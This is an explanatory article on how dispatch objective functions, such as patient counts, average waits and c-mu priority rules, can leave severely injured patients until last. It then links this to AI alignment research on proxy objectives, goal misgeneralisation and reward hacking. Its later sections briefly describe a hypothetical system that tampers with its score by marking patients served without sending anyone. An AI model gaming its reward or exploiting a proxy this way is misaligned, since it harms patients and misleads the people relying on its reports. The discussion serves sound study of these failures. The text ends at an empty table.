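# Encoding fairness in AI objectives: ambulance dispatch and the severely injured

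## What an ambulance dispatcher decides, and what an objective function is

An ambulance dispatcher decides which emergency calls get an ambulance, which ambulance goes, and who waits. At most call centres a person makes these decisions, using a script and a few fixed rules. For more than fifty years researchers have also written software that makes or suggests them. Such software needs a definition of a good plan that a computer can calculate with. Engineers call this definition the objective function. It is a formula that scores each possible plan, and the software looks for the plan with the highest (or lowest) score.

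Choosing the formula is partly a moral decision. A severely injured patient usually takes more ambulance time than a lightly injured one, because the crew has more to do on the scene and then has to drive to a hospital. A formula that rewards a large total, such as the number of patients served in a shift, can therefore disadvantage the people who most need help. Making a dispatch objective fair means writing a formula that doesn't do this by accident, and knowing how much the change worsens service for everyone else.

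### One call, from the phone to the next job

Suppose a car hits a cyclist. A bystander phones, and a call-taker asks scripted questions, where each answer determines the next question. *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (Guigues, Kleywegt and Nascimento, 2026) describes systems in which the answers put the emergency into one of 30 to 40 complaint types, each with 4 to 17 subtypes. The subtype determines how urgent the response is and what kind of crew should go.

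Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. When one accident causes many casualties, crews sort them again on the scene, commonly with coloured tags, though the details vary by country. Red means a life-threatening injury that needs treatment at once, yellow a serious injury that can wait a while, and green a minor one (many green patients can walk). Black is for the dead and, in many schemes, for people so badly hurt that the crew doesn't expect to save them with the means at hand. So even before software was involved, triage did not always put the worst injured first.

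Call-takers have to do a good deal of guessing about a patient's condition over the phone, and only the crew on the scene finds out what it really is. *Ambulance Allocation for Patient-Centered Care* (Stratman, Boutilier and Albert, 2025) models this error with a table of probabilities, which gives the likelihood of each true condition given what the call-taker believes. The dangerous error for the severely injured is under-triage, which means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, because no formula can give priority to someone the call-taker has classified as a minor case. Sorting by type still seems worthwhile. *Optimization-based Operation of an Ambulance Fleet* (Guigues, Kleywegt and Nascimento, 2022) cites a 1999 British analysis which found that the benefits of sorting outweighed the risk of misclassification.

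Then the dispatcher has to pick a vehicle. The simplest rule is to send the closest available ambulance, but crews differ in what they can do. If a basic ambulance is 10 minutes away and one with advanced equipment and training is 20 minutes away, the better choice depends on the emergency. In a cardiac arrest the minutes matter more, while some other emergencies need drugs that only the advanced crew can give. The dispatcher can also put the call in a queue, either because no vehicle is free or because the call isn't urgent and only two or three vehicles are left for more serious ones.

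The crew drives to the cyclist, treats him, takes him to a hospital if he needs one, waits there until the emergency department takes over his care, and cleans the vehicle, occasionally at a separate station. The dispatcher then decides which waiting patient the ambulance should go to next or, if nobody is waiting, where it should park. In the research literature, this is the "ambulance reassignment decision", and choosing a response to a new call is the "ambulance selection decision".

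All of those minutes matter to people who have nothing to do with the cyclist. Rautenstrauß and Schiffer (2025), in *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services*, model the connection in a simple way. An ambulance sets off for its next patient when its last job ends or when the new call comes in, whichever is later, and then has to drive there. The next patient's wait $w$ is therefore

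$$w = \max(c, e) + \tau - e,$$

where $c$ is the time at which the last job ends, $e$ the time of the new call and $\tau$ the driving time. Say the ambulance takes on the cyclist at 14:00 and needs an hour for him, hospital included. At 14:10 a second call comes in from eight minutes away, and no other vehicle is free. The second patient gets help at 15:08, after 58 minutes. If the cyclist had needed only a bandage and the job had lasted 20 minutes, the second patient (still eight minutes away) would have waited 18. With a larger fleet another ambulance can often step in, but it may have to come from further off, and it leaves its own district uncovered while it is gone.

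### The parts of an objective

An objective function for dispatch has two parts that people often confuse. The measure is the quantity recorded for each patient, such as whether they were served, how many minutes they waited, or their chance of survival. The aggregation rule combines the patients' measures into one score, for example by taking the sum, the average or the worst value.

An example with three patients and two plans shows the effect of the aggregation rule alone. The patients wait 4, 6 and 20 minutes under plan A, and 9, 10 and 11 minutes under plan B.

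| Aggregation rule | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 10 min | 10 min | tie |
| Patients reached within 8 minutes | 2 | 0 | A |
| Longest wait | 20 min | 11 min | B |

Every row uses the same measure, minutes waited, yet the three rules give three different answers. None of the rules accounts for who is badly hurt. The numbers in the table would be the same even if the patient who waits 20 minutes under plan A were the one with the red tag.

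Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, write the general problem in one line:

$$\max_{d}\ \{\, W(U(d)) \;:\; d \in S \,\}.$$

Here $d$ is a plan for who gets what, $U(d)$ is the list of everyone's measures under that plan, $W$ is the aggregation rule, and $S$ is the set of plans that the constraints allow. A constraint is a condition that every acceptable plan must meet, whatever its score. Some constraints only reflect facts, such as that a service can't send out more ambulances than it owns, but others reflect many of the ethical choices.

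In the model of Stratman and colleagues, for example, the objective is to maximise the number of patients whom crews can properly treat at home or take somewhere other than an emergency department. A woman with a crushed pelvis can't be one of those patients, so she adds nothing to the score. She gets an ambulance because separate constraints require that every patient gets at least one unit and care that meets their needs. The objective alone is therefore misleading about how the model treats her, and deleting those constraints to speed up the calculation would change the model's ethics even though the objective stayed the same.

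A policy is a rule that gives a decision for every possible situation. "Send the closest available ambulance" is a policy. It doesn't include a score, although one can score its results. In Rautenstrauß and Schiffer's work, the measure is response time, the aggregation rule is the mean over all calls, and the policy is what their software learns. When no ambulance is free, calls wait in order of arrival. The model records each call's location, time, drop-off point and length of service, but not its urgency, so a cardiac arrest and a sprained ankle that each wait ten minutes add the same amount to the score.

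Planning and learning are two ways to get from an objective to decisions. A planner computes the best-scoring plan for the current situation. Guigues and colleagues (2022) solve such a problem every time a call comes in or an ambulance becomes free, using sampled scenarios to represent future calls. The calculation takes at most a few seconds for a city the size of Rio de Janeiro. A reinforcement-learning agent instead learns a policy by trial and error. It makes decisions in a simulator, receives a number called the reward after them, and adjusts its policy to increase the total reward. Hua and Zaman (2020), in *Optimal Dispatch in Emergency Service System via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a dispatch policy this way and reported that it beat a short-sighted benchmark in numerical experiments. The agents in Allen, Pearn and Monks (2021), in *Developing an OpenAI Gym-compatible framework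 and simulation environment*, learned where ambulances should wait between calls. All of them did better than random placement, a weak benchmark.

Rautenstrauß and Schiffer's approach falls somewhere in between. They work out the best decisions for periods in which every call is already known, then train a model to imitate those decisions without knowing future calls. In all of these methods, a person still chooses what the score or reward counts. According to Chen and Hooker, fairness is harder to build into the reinforcement-learning version because the decisions come one after another and each changes the situation for the next.

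### Two things that go by the name of fairness

Suppose a patient with a red tag and a patient with a green tag are in the same street. Most people would say that the ambulance should go to the red-tagged patient first, and that doing the opposite would be unfair. The literature calls this priority for those in greater need vertical equity. Now suppose two people have equally severe hip fractures, one in a city, six minutes from an ambulance station, and the other in a village 25 minutes away. If the villager always waits four times as long, that may also be unfair, but the concern is then horizontal equity, the equal treatment of people with equal need.

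A service might send every ambulance to red patients first and still leave those in the countryside waiting far longer than those in town. It might also even out waits between town and country to the point that no patient gets priority. The law sometimes allows part of the gap between town and country. The German state of Thuringia, for example, sets a response time of 12 minutes for densely populated areas and 15 for sparsely populated ones.

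That example comes from Zahorka, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling IN out-of-hospital emergency medical services*, a scoping review (a survey that maps a field without grading the quality of each study). Most of the fairness measures they found compare places. One model raises coverage in the worst-covered area, another evens out differences between municipalities, and a third spreads air ambulance bases across Norway so that thinly populated regions don't lose out. Their table of performance measures lists "prioritization of severe incidents" under patient outcomes, not under equity and fairness. Readers of a paper that calls an ambulance model "fair" should therefore check what is being equalised. It is usually service between places, and a plan could achieve that while leaving the severely injured until last in every district.

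### What researchers measure

Zahorka and colleagues reviewed 183 publications from 2010 to 2024, including 150 case studies and 33 reviews. For the 83 published from 2018 onwards, they also examined how researchers judge whether a model works. Seventy of the 83 used time-based measures: average or median response time, the longest response time, or the share of calls that an ambulance reaches within a set limit, often 15 minutes for 90% of calls. Four used a probability of survival.

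"Response time" can be measured in several ways. The clock can start when the phone rings, when the call-taker asks for an ambulance or when the crew gets its instructions, and it can stop when the vehicle arrives or when someone reaches the patient. Guigues and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that many services also pool all their calls before computing the figure, so urgent and trivial calls count equally. Zahorka and colleagues trace the measure's popularity to a 1979 study by Mickey Eisenberg, which linked faster response to better survival after cardiac arrest, although Eisenberg warned that response time was not enough evidence of a good outcome. Response time is also easy to measure and to explain to the public, which probably accounts for much of its continued use.

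### What AI does in dispatch in 2026

Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. The figure combines centres that rely on AI every day with centres that are still evaluating it. Respondents thought centres should first use AI for routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls.

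Much of the software that dispatch centres have installed listens to calls. In Snohomish County, Washington, a system named CORA follows emergency calls and ticks off the questions that the human call-taker has covered, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*. A second system, AVA, answers the non-emergency line by itself and ranks those calls by urgency. During the first 48 hours of a storm, that line received about 2,500 calls, and AVA passed 149 of them to human dispatchers as possible emergencies. The article doesn't report how many real emergencies AVA failed to flag, which would be the most useful figure for judging its triage. Milwaukee uses its system to train new call-takers and review recordings, but not on live calls, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Milwaukee Infusing AI Into 911 Emergency Calls* (2026). Seattle's fire department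 had AI analyse medical 911 calls for more than two years, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026).

Other systems forecast demand and place vehicles where calls are expected. United Hatzalah, a volunteer emergency service in Israel, has connected 20 new ambulances to a command centre that predicts where the next calls will come from and stations crews nearby. i24NEWS's *United Hatzalah deploys AI-powered ambulance network to predict medical emergencies* reports an accuracy of about 90%. That is the organisation's own figure, and it means little without a definition of a correct prediction, including the size of the area and the length of time it covers.

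An objective function most directly affects who waits when software uses it to choose which ambulance goes to which patient, but such software is still largely confined to simulation. In a numerical study using San Francisco's 911 data, Rautenstrauß and Schiffer cut mean response time by up to 30% compared with the usual fixed rules. *Selective Ambulance Dispatch Under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty* (2026), also a simulation study, compares sending one ambulance with sending one from each of two depots and using whichever arrives first. Sending two helps the patient at hand but occupies a second vehicle that somebody else might need. In the review by Zahorka and colleagues, only 23 of the 109 case studies that used data from real services indicated any form of implementation, which mostly meant giving the results to officials and practitioners. Most services still send the closest available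 ambulance. Among the exceptions is a low-cost tracking and dispatch tool that researchers built and introduced with an ambulance provider in Mexico. Another group has worked with practitioners in northern Italy on a system that shows dispatchers how many fewer people a plan covers when it spreads coverage more fairly between areas, and lets them simulate a plan before choosing it.

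## How maximising the number of patients served leaves out the severely injured

A throughput objective scores a plan by the number of patients a service treats in a given time. The severely injured usually take the most ambulance time, but each adds only one to the score, like any other patient. A plan that leaves them out can therefore score higher than any plan that includes them, even though counting every patient equally looks neutral.

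### One ambulance, 240 minutes, fifteen patients

Suppose one ambulance has 240 minutes left in its shift. Counting driving time, twelve lightly injured patients need 20 minutes each, and three severely injured patients need 60 minutes each because the crew has to take them to hospital. Helping everyone would take 12 × 20 + 3 × 60 = 420 minutes, so the crew can't help them all.

If the crew takes $k$ of the severely injured, it has $240 - 60k$ minutes left, which is enough for $12 - 3k$ of the lightly injured. The score is therefore

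$$k + (12 - 3k) = 12 - 2k.$$

| Severely injured served | Lightly injured served | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |

Serving a severely injured patient adds one to the count but takes time in which the ambulance could serve three other people. Software that maximises the count therefore picks the plan in the top row, which keeps the ambulance busy for all 240 minutes and helps nobody with a severe injury. That plan serves twice as many patients as the one that rescues all three severely injured people.

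The formula contains no term for severity. The severely injured lose out because their calls tend to take longer. If a severely injured patient needed only ten minutes, the same software would send the crew to him first, and it would drop a man with a sprained wrist who lived an hour's round trip away. An engineer won't find the problem by reading the formula, because it comes from the durations in the data.

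The severely injured are the last to benefit from more ambulance time. With 300 minutes instead of 240, the best plan serves all 12 lightly injured patients and one severely injured patient. It includes all three severely injured patients only at 420 minutes. When capacity shrinks, the severely injured are the first to drop out of the plan. A test on a quiet day, with enough ambulances for everyone, would therefore not reveal the problem, which would show up after a train crash.

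### Score per minute of ambulance time

The same reasoning works for any mix of patients. Let $v_i$ be the score for serving patient $i$, $p_i$ the minutes the patient takes, and $T$ the minutes available. The software decides whether to serve each patient ($x_i = 1$) or not ($x_i = 0$):

$$\max \sum_i v_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i p_i x_i \le T.$$

This is the knapsack problem, named after a hiker choosing the most valuable items for a bag that holds a limited weight. Here the limit is on minutes, so the objective favours patients who earn more score per minute, $v_i / p_i$. In the example, a lightly injured patient earns 1/20 of a point per minute and a severely injured one earns 1/60, so moving an hour from severely injured to lightly injured patients raises the score for that hour from one point to three. To reverse the result, a severely injured patient would have to count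 for more than three lightly injured ones.

When every patient scores one point, picking the quickest patients first is optimal. Any nine patients take at least as long as the nine quickest, so if the nine quickest don't fit into the shift, no other nine will. When scores differ, picking patients by score per minute can go wrong near the end of the shift, because a crew can't serve part of a patient. Suppose 60 minutes remain and two patients are waiting, one who takes 20 minutes and scores 1 point and one who takes 60 minutes and scores 2.5. The first has the higher score per minute, but serving her leaves too little time for the second, so the crew scores 1 point instead of 2.5. Solvers check for such cases. These cases matter less when there are many patients and the shift is long, and score per minute is then a good guide to who gets left out.

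By contrast, the triage protocols in use for mass-casualty incidents set a patient's priority by injuries alone, regardless of how long the patient will occupy an ambulance, according to Jacobson, Argon and Ziya (2012). A service could therefore have crews who tag patients by injury and dispatch software that ranks the same patients by duration, without anyone having decided that the software's ranking should override the crews'.

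Service time still matters if the score counts deaths. *Scheduling Impatient Jobs in a Clearing System with Insights on Patient Triage* (Argon, Ziya and Righter, 2007) models one server trying to lose as few patients as possible from a fixed group. Each patient has a service time and a "lifetime", which is how long they can wait before it is too late. The choice is easy when the patient with the least time left is also the quickest to treat, but in ambulance work that patient often takes the longest. Suppose one patient needs 60 minutes and must get help at once, while three others need 20 minutes each and can wait at most 50. Starting with the first patient saves only him, while starting with the other three saves all of them and loses him. An objective that minimises deaths would therefore leave the first patient to die, although here, unlike in the shift example, the patients treated ahead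 of him would have died if he had gone first.

### Average waiting time

A service might instead aim to keep the average wait short while still helping everyone. Suppose the crew works for all 420 minutes and helps the same fifteen patients, so that only the order can vary. The table gives the average time, in minutes from the start, until the crew finishes with a patient.

| Order | Lightly injured | Severely injured | All 15 |
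|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly injured first | 130 | 360 | 176 |
| Severely injured first | 310 | 120 | 272 |

Putting the lightly injured first cuts the overall average wait by 96 minutes, but the first severely injured patient waits four hours for a crew, and the last reaches hospital seven hours after the start. The average falls because twelve lightly injured patients each wait three hours less, while three severely injured patients each wait four hours more.

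Taking the shortest job first gives the lowest average completion time (Lenstra and Shmoys, 2020, *Elements of Scheduling*), because a long job adds least to the total when nobody is waiting behind it. If the crew starts with a 60-minute patient while 14 others wait, that hour adds 60 minutes to the times of all 15 people, or 900 minutes in total. If the same patient comes last, the hour adds only 60 minutes, all of them to his own time.

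The more general version gives each patient a weight. Smith (1956), in *Various optimizers for single‐stage production*, showed that taking jobs in descending order of $w_j / p_j$ minimises the weighted sum of completion times $\sum_j w_j C_j$. Here $C_j$ is the time at which job $j$ ends, $p_j$ is its duration, and $w_j$ is how much each minute of its delay counts. The rule works for any kind of job, so it applies to patients as well as to production.

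The proof that Lenstra and Shmoys's textbook gives takes only a few lines. Take any order of jobs and look at two neighbours, $i$ and then $j$. Swap them. Everybody else's time stays the same, because the two jobs together still take as long as before. Job $j$ now ends $p_i$ minutes earlier, which saves $w_j p_i$. Job $i$ ends $p_j$ minutes later, which costs $w_i p_j$. The swap pays whenever

$$w_j p_i > w_i p_j, \quad \text{that is, whenever} \quad \frac{w_j}{p_j} > \frac{w_i}{p_i}.$$

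So if a job with a higher ratio comes directly after one with a lower ratio, swapping them improves the plan, and the best plans serve jobs in descending order of ratio. This ratio is the same score per minute that determined who got served in the knapsack problem, but here it determines who goes first. An average with equal weights therefore ranks patients the same way a throughput objective does.

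Lenstra and Shmoys also report that interrupting a job, or letting the machine stand idle, can't improve the result when all jobs are present from the start. When jobs arrive over time, idling sometimes improves it. Suppose a severely injured patient (60 minutes) calls an ambulance at 14:00, and the dispatch software correctly forecasts that three lightly injured ones (20 minutes each) will call at 14:05. If the ambulance leaves at once, the four patients spend an average of 86 minutes between their call and the end of their treatment. If it waits five minutes, takes the three lightly injured patients and then goes to the first caller, the average drops to 61. Minimising the average therefore favours holding back a free ambulance from a severely injured patient, and better forecasts make such a plan easier to find.

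Current research still commonly uses averages, such as the mean response time in Rautenstrauß and Schiffer's model. That model treats an emergency that needs several ambulances as several requests, a moment apart, so a crash that needs three ambulances counts three times in the average. This gives extra weight to some serious emergencies, apparently as a side effect of the modelling, but not to one severely injured person who needs a single ambulance.

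### Starvation

In the waiting-time examples, the list of patients was fixed or nearly so, and the severely injured eventually reached the front of the queue after the others had been served. A real service gets new calls all day. For this situation, queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a version of Smith's rule called the c-mu rule. Here $c$ is the cost of keeping a patient waiting for an hour, and $\mu$ is the number of such patients one ambulance can deal with in an hour. Whenever an ambulance becomes free, it goes to the kind of patient with the highest $c \times \mu$. In the shift example, $\mu$ is 3 for the lightly injured and 1 for the severely injured, so with equal costs the lightly injured always go first.

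Van Mieghem (1994), in *Dynamic Scheduling with Convex Delay Costs*, traces the rule to Smith's work on fixed sets of jobs and credits Cox and Smith (a different Smith) with apparently the first proof for jobs that arrive at random. He calls the rule robust because it is optimal in many settings, as long as each extra hour of waiting is as bad as the one before.

Under such a rule, new short jobs can keep pushing a long one back. Computer scientists call this starvation, because they met it in operating systems, where a long program could wait indefinitely for the processor while short ones kept arriving. The effect on a patient is easy to calculate. Suppose lightly injured people call every 25 minutes on average and take 20 minutes each, so that they alone occupy 80% of the ambulance's time. A severely injured man calls when the crew has 60 minutes of such work ahead of it. If the service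 took calls in order of arrival, he would wait an hour. If it takes the shortest job first, the new calls during that hour bring, on average, another 48 minutes of work, and all of it goes ahead of him. During those 48 minutes another 38 minutes of work come in, and so on. His average wait is

$$60 \times (1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots) = \frac{60}{1 - 0.8} = 300 \text{ minutes.}$$

If the lightly injured took up 90% of the ambulance's time, the severely injured patient's average wait would be ten hours. At 100%, the calculated wait has no limit. This can happen even in a service with enough capacity overall, because a few busy hours are enough to delay a patient who can't wait that long.

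With several ambulances of different kinds, the c-mu rule can make a queue unstable. *On Learning the cμ Rule in Single and Parallel Server Networks* (2018) describes two servers and two queues where both servers rank the first queue higher. The second queue gets service only when fewer than two jobs are in the first. If its jobs arrive faster than they can be served in those periods, the queue grows without limit. The same can happen with a basic ambulance that can treat only the lightly injured and an advanced one that can treat anybody. Reserving the advanced ambulance for the severely injured could keep both queues short if there weren't too many calls of either kind. The c-mu rule with equal costs instead sends both ambulances to the lightly injured whenever at least two of them need help, so the severely injured get only the advanced ambulance's remaining time.

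The usual remedy is ageing, which means raising a job's priority the longer it waits. Van Mieghem's generalised c-mu rule does this by letting the cost of delay rise faster as the wait grows. For each group, it multiplies $\mu$ by the cost of the next minute for the patient who has waited longest. If the cost is the square of the waiting time, the next minute's cost is twice as high for a patient who has waited 40 minutes as for one who has waited 20. A severely injured patient, with a third of the other group's $\mu$, moves to the front once he has waited more than three times as long as any lightly injured patient in the queue. He no longer waits forever, but he still waits longer because his job takes longer. Van Mieghem proves that the rule comes close to the lowest possible total cost when a system runs near full capacity, which is when priorities matter most. The proof requires costs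 whose growth never slows down, but a patient's risk of death can't keep growing that way for long because it can't exceed 100%.

Designers of learning systems try to get a similar effect through the reward. *A Cross-Layered Multi-Drone Coordination for Medical Supply Delivery during Disaster Response Management* (2026) trains drones to carry medical supplies to patients with different priorities. The reward for a delivery is

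$$R_i = R_{\text{goal}} \cdot \frac{t_i^{\text{rem}}}{T_{\max}} \cdot w_i(t),$$

where $t_i^{\text{rem}}$ is the time the patient has left, $T_{\max}$ scales it, and $w_i(t)$ is a priority that can change while the patient waits. With the priority held fixed, a patient with a tenth of the time left is worth a tenth of the full reward, so the delivery term alone would make it attractive to write off people whom the drones had already neglected. Two penalties work against this, one for every patient still waiting at each step and one for every patient whose time runs out. The neglected patients whom the designers had in mind were the low-priority ones. Starvation can hit either group, and a rule that always puts the severely injured first can leave the lightly injured waiting all day.

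If the penalty per waiting patient is the same at every step and for every patient, it adds up to the total waiting time, and shortest job first is the best way to reduce that. On its own, such a penalty would encourage the neglect it is meant to prevent. It helps only in combination with terms for priority or expired deadlines. The drone paper states that no single component guarantees equitable service.

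### A disaster model with the two goals in opposite order

The shift example is deliberately simple, with one vehicle and no map. Aringhieri, Bigharaz and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in ambulance routing for post disaster management*, measured the same conflict in a much more detailed model. In their model of a disaster's aftermath, red patients must go to hospital, while crews can treat green patients on the spot. An ambulance carries one red patient at a time and treats nobody else on the way. It must start and end its shift at a hospital within a fixed number of minutes.

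The model is a team orienteering problem, in which several vehicles collect points by visiting stops on a map but don't have time to visit them all. Visiting a green patient earns 5, 10 or 15 points, depending on urgency. Red patients earn no points, but a constraint requires an ambulance to pick up every red patient. Green patients get at most one visit and may get none.

Two quantities describe a plan. $C_{\max}$ is the time at which a crew hands over the last red patient at a hospital, and $\sigma_G$ is the total score of the green patients who got treatment. Aringhieri and colleagues combine them in two ways:

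$$\min\ z_f = \alpha_1 C_{\max} - \sigma_G \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max\ z_e = \alpha_2\, \sigma_G - C_{\max}.$$

$\alpha_1$ is the sum of all green scores plus one, and $\alpha_2$ is the length of the shift plus one. In the "fairness" version ($z_f$), getting the last red patient to hospital one minute sooner therefore outweighs all the green patients together. In the "efficiency" version ($z_e$), one extra point of green score outweighs any delay to the red patients that the shift allows. In both versions, the lower-priority goal matters only between plans that tie on the higher one.

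The 24 synthetic test cases, eight each with 10, 25 and 50 patients, are set on a square of 900 km² where ambulances average 50 km/h. They differ in the positions of the patients, in whether the red patients are clustered or scattered, and in the number of hospitals and ambulances. Green patients take 5 to 35 minutes to treat on the spot. Red patients take only 2 to 15 minutes on the spot, but the ambulance must then drive them to a hospital and spend ten minutes there. In this model, the severely injured take up a lot of ambulance time because of transport. The shifts are long enough to serve all the red patients but usually not all the green ones.

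For the ten-patient cases a standard solver found the best plan under each objective. All times are in minutes.

| Ambulances and red patients | Shift | Last red handover, red first | Last red handover, green score first | Green score, red first | Green score, green score first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ambulance, 3 clustered | 248 | 182 | 246 | 25 | 45 |
| 1 ambulance, 3 scattered | 248 | 138 | 244 | 30 | 45 |
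| 1 ambulance, 4 clustered | 315 | 219 | 303 | 40 | 55 |
| 1 ambulance, 4 scattered | 315 | 241 | 305 | 25 | 40 |
| 2 ambulances, 3 clustered | 135 | 88 | 121 | 25 | 50 |
| 2 ambulances, 3 scattered | 135 | 73 | 134 | 25 | 45 |
| 2 ambulances, 4 clustered | 135 | 88 | 125 | 30 | 55 |
| 2 ambulances, 4 scattered | 135 | 94 | 127 | 15 | 55 |

The second row is closest to the shift example, with one ambulance, three severely injured patients and seven lightly injured ones. The last red patient reaches hospital after 138 minutes when red patients come first, but after 244 minutes when the green score does. The green score rises from 30 to 45 out of a possible 55. Across the eight cases, putting the green score first makes the last red handover 27% to 84% later.

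When the optimiser maximises the green score first, the last red handover falls within 14 minutes of the end of the shift in every row. This is probably partly because each ambulance has to finish at a hospital anyway. If its last patient is red, the drive to deliver that patient is also the final drive it had to make, and the minutes saved can go to another green patient. The optimiser does minimise the delay for red patients, but only after making the green score as high as possible, which leaves almost no room to reduce the delay.

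The standard solver was too slow for an emergency in the cases with 25 and 50 patients, so Aringhieri and colleagues wrote a faster search method. It groups nearby patients, plans a route for each ambulance, and then repeatedly swaps, moves and adds patients to improve the routes. When the search stalls, one step removes the third of the green patients on a route with the lowest score per minute, counting the time spent driving to them, treating them and driving on. Because driving time counts, this step also works against lightly injured people in remote places.

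On these 16 larger cases, putting the green score first delayed the last red handover by 41% on average, with a range from 20% to 93%. In the most extreme case, with 25 patients, the handover moved from 84 minutes to 162. Putting the red patients first reduced the green score by 30% on average, with a range from 7% to 46%. This reduction is the price of fairness, the share of the best attainable total that a service gives up when it imposes a fairness rule. Whether the red patients were clustered or scattered made no significant difference.

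The paper also gives the same two averages from the opposite starting point, as a 28% earlier handover and a 46% higher green score. The plans are the same, but the percentages have different denominators. Quoting the 46% gain in efficiency next to the 28% gain in fairness makes the efficient plan look better, while quoting the 41% delay next to the 30% loss of score makes the fairer plan look better.

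The results for the larger cases come from a search that doesn't guarantee the best plan. On the eight small cases, where the best plan is known, the search found it every time with the green score first, but only six times with the red patients first. In the other two cases, it brought in the last red patient 7 and 13 minutes later than necessary. If it made similar errors on the larger cases, the true delay from putting the green score first is somewhat greater than the figures above. Fair plans also took about ten times as long to compute with the standard solver.

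The model doesn't include deaths or patients getting worse while they wait, so it can't show what an extra 106 minutes would do to somebody with internal bleeding. All patients are known at the start, so it also can't show a patient waiting indefinitely because new calls keep taking priority. Nor can it show the severely injured being abandoned, because even the efficiency version has to collect every red patient and leaves only green patients behind.

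Both versions need that constraint. Without it, the efficiency version would leave red patients where they were whenever ambulances could use the time to raise the green score, because collecting red patients takes time and adds nothing to that score. The fairness version would also fail, because $C_{\max}$ measures how late the last red patient reaches hospital, and the easiest way to make it small is to collect no red patients.

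## The difference between a stated objective and the purpose of a task

An ambulance service buys dispatch software because it wants injured people to get help. In the shift example, the plan with the highest patient count leaves out all three severely injured people. The managers, crews and public would all have rejected that plan, but nobody wrote the objection down because it seemed too obvious.

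The number of patients served is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people really want. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) traces the problem of AI alignment to differences between the reward function a designer specifies and the values of users and anyone else the system affects. The count-maximising dispatcher fits this description, even though it is simple software without a bug. It finds the best plan according to its formula, but the formula omits something that everybody took for granted.

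### Other faults with the same result

Several other faults could also leave the severely injured until last, and each needs a different repair.

The software might be bad at planning. The search method of Aringhieri and colleagues, for instance, sometimes missed the best plan when red patients came first, and a better search would fix that. But if the objective is a count, a better search makes things worse, because it will drop a severely injured patient whom a weaker search might have included by accident.

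A learning system can also pick up the wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Suppose the reward gives severe injuries their proper weight, but every severe injury in the training simulator happens on a motorway. The agent may learn to favour motorways and neglect a man with a stab wound in a flat. Because the reward was already correct, rewriting it wouldn't fix this, but more varied training might.

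A system might tamper with its score, for example by marking patients as served without sending anybody. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, their term for cases where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor results by the true standard. They consider the boundary imprecise, because a reward function that accounted for the effects of tampering could in principle rule it out. The count-maximising dispatcher doesn't tamper, since the twelve patients it counts really do get help. An auditor who checked its records against the crews' logs would find no discrepancy.

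### Why instructions leave things out

A human ambulance crew told to help as many people as possible still wouldn't drive past a woman with a crushed pelvis. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain the difference between a stated objective and the purpose of a task with an example about moving boxes. A robot earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward function doesn't mention vases. A human worker paid per box would walk around the vase even if her contract didn't mention vases, because she knows she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms, and courts and customs supply them when a contract has a gap.

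Writing a longer contract doesn't solve the problem. Designers can't foresee every situation, covering the ones they do foresee takes effort, and some things people value can't be rewarded with current techniques. Designers also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

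The right way to fill a gap also depends on the circumstances. If the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody cares about the vase, unless it is sacred to those patients. In dispatch, "Don't leave the worst injured until last" seems a safe implied term on an ordinary day, but crews deliberately depart from it when they give black tags after a disaster. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a robot would need the human ability to predict what a community will condemn. They propose this as a research programme and don't have a method for it.

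They also draw on economic research about jobs with several parts, some easier to measure than others. An auto repair shop that pays mechanics per completed repair encourages them to mislead customers about which repairs they need. A school that pays teachers by test scores gets more test preparation and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. For an ambulance service, this suggests that giving less weight to the number of patients, or leaving it out of the objective, could improve the care of patients whose benefit is hard to measure.

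### What happens to whatever the proxy omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about the gap between a stated objective and the purpose of a task. In its model, a human cares about $L$ attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A robot's proxy objective includes only $J$ of them, where $J < L$. Every attribute uses up a shared resource, so the robot can't raise all of them without limit. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level. The robot changes the world gradually, through feasible states, and the proxy either reaches its maximum or keeps rising without limit.

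Their first result is that if this process settles down, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible level. To prove this, suppose an unmentioned attribute were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise a mentioned attribute, and get a higher proxy score, so the process hadn't settled down. The robot would do this without any hostility towards the unmentioned attribute, because it has another use for the resource.

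This alone doesn't prove the outcome is bad, since the human might like the trade. In the paper's example of a bad outcome, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The human values their sum, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each and the other two at about 6.8 each, for a total of 17.6. A system that maximises revenue plus engagement first raises the total to 20, when all four stand at 5, and someone who evaluated it at this halfway point would recommend it. But it continues until revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and the others fall to zero (taking zero as the minimum), which lowers the total to 14.1.

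The second result gives the exact conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually leaves the human arbitrarily badly off. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute the proxy leaves out must be able to fall low enough. Diminishing returns are a typical reason the first condition holds. The result does not depend on which optimisation algorithm is used.

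The model fits ambulance dispatch only in part.

| Assumption | Situation in dispatch | Fit |
|---|---|---|
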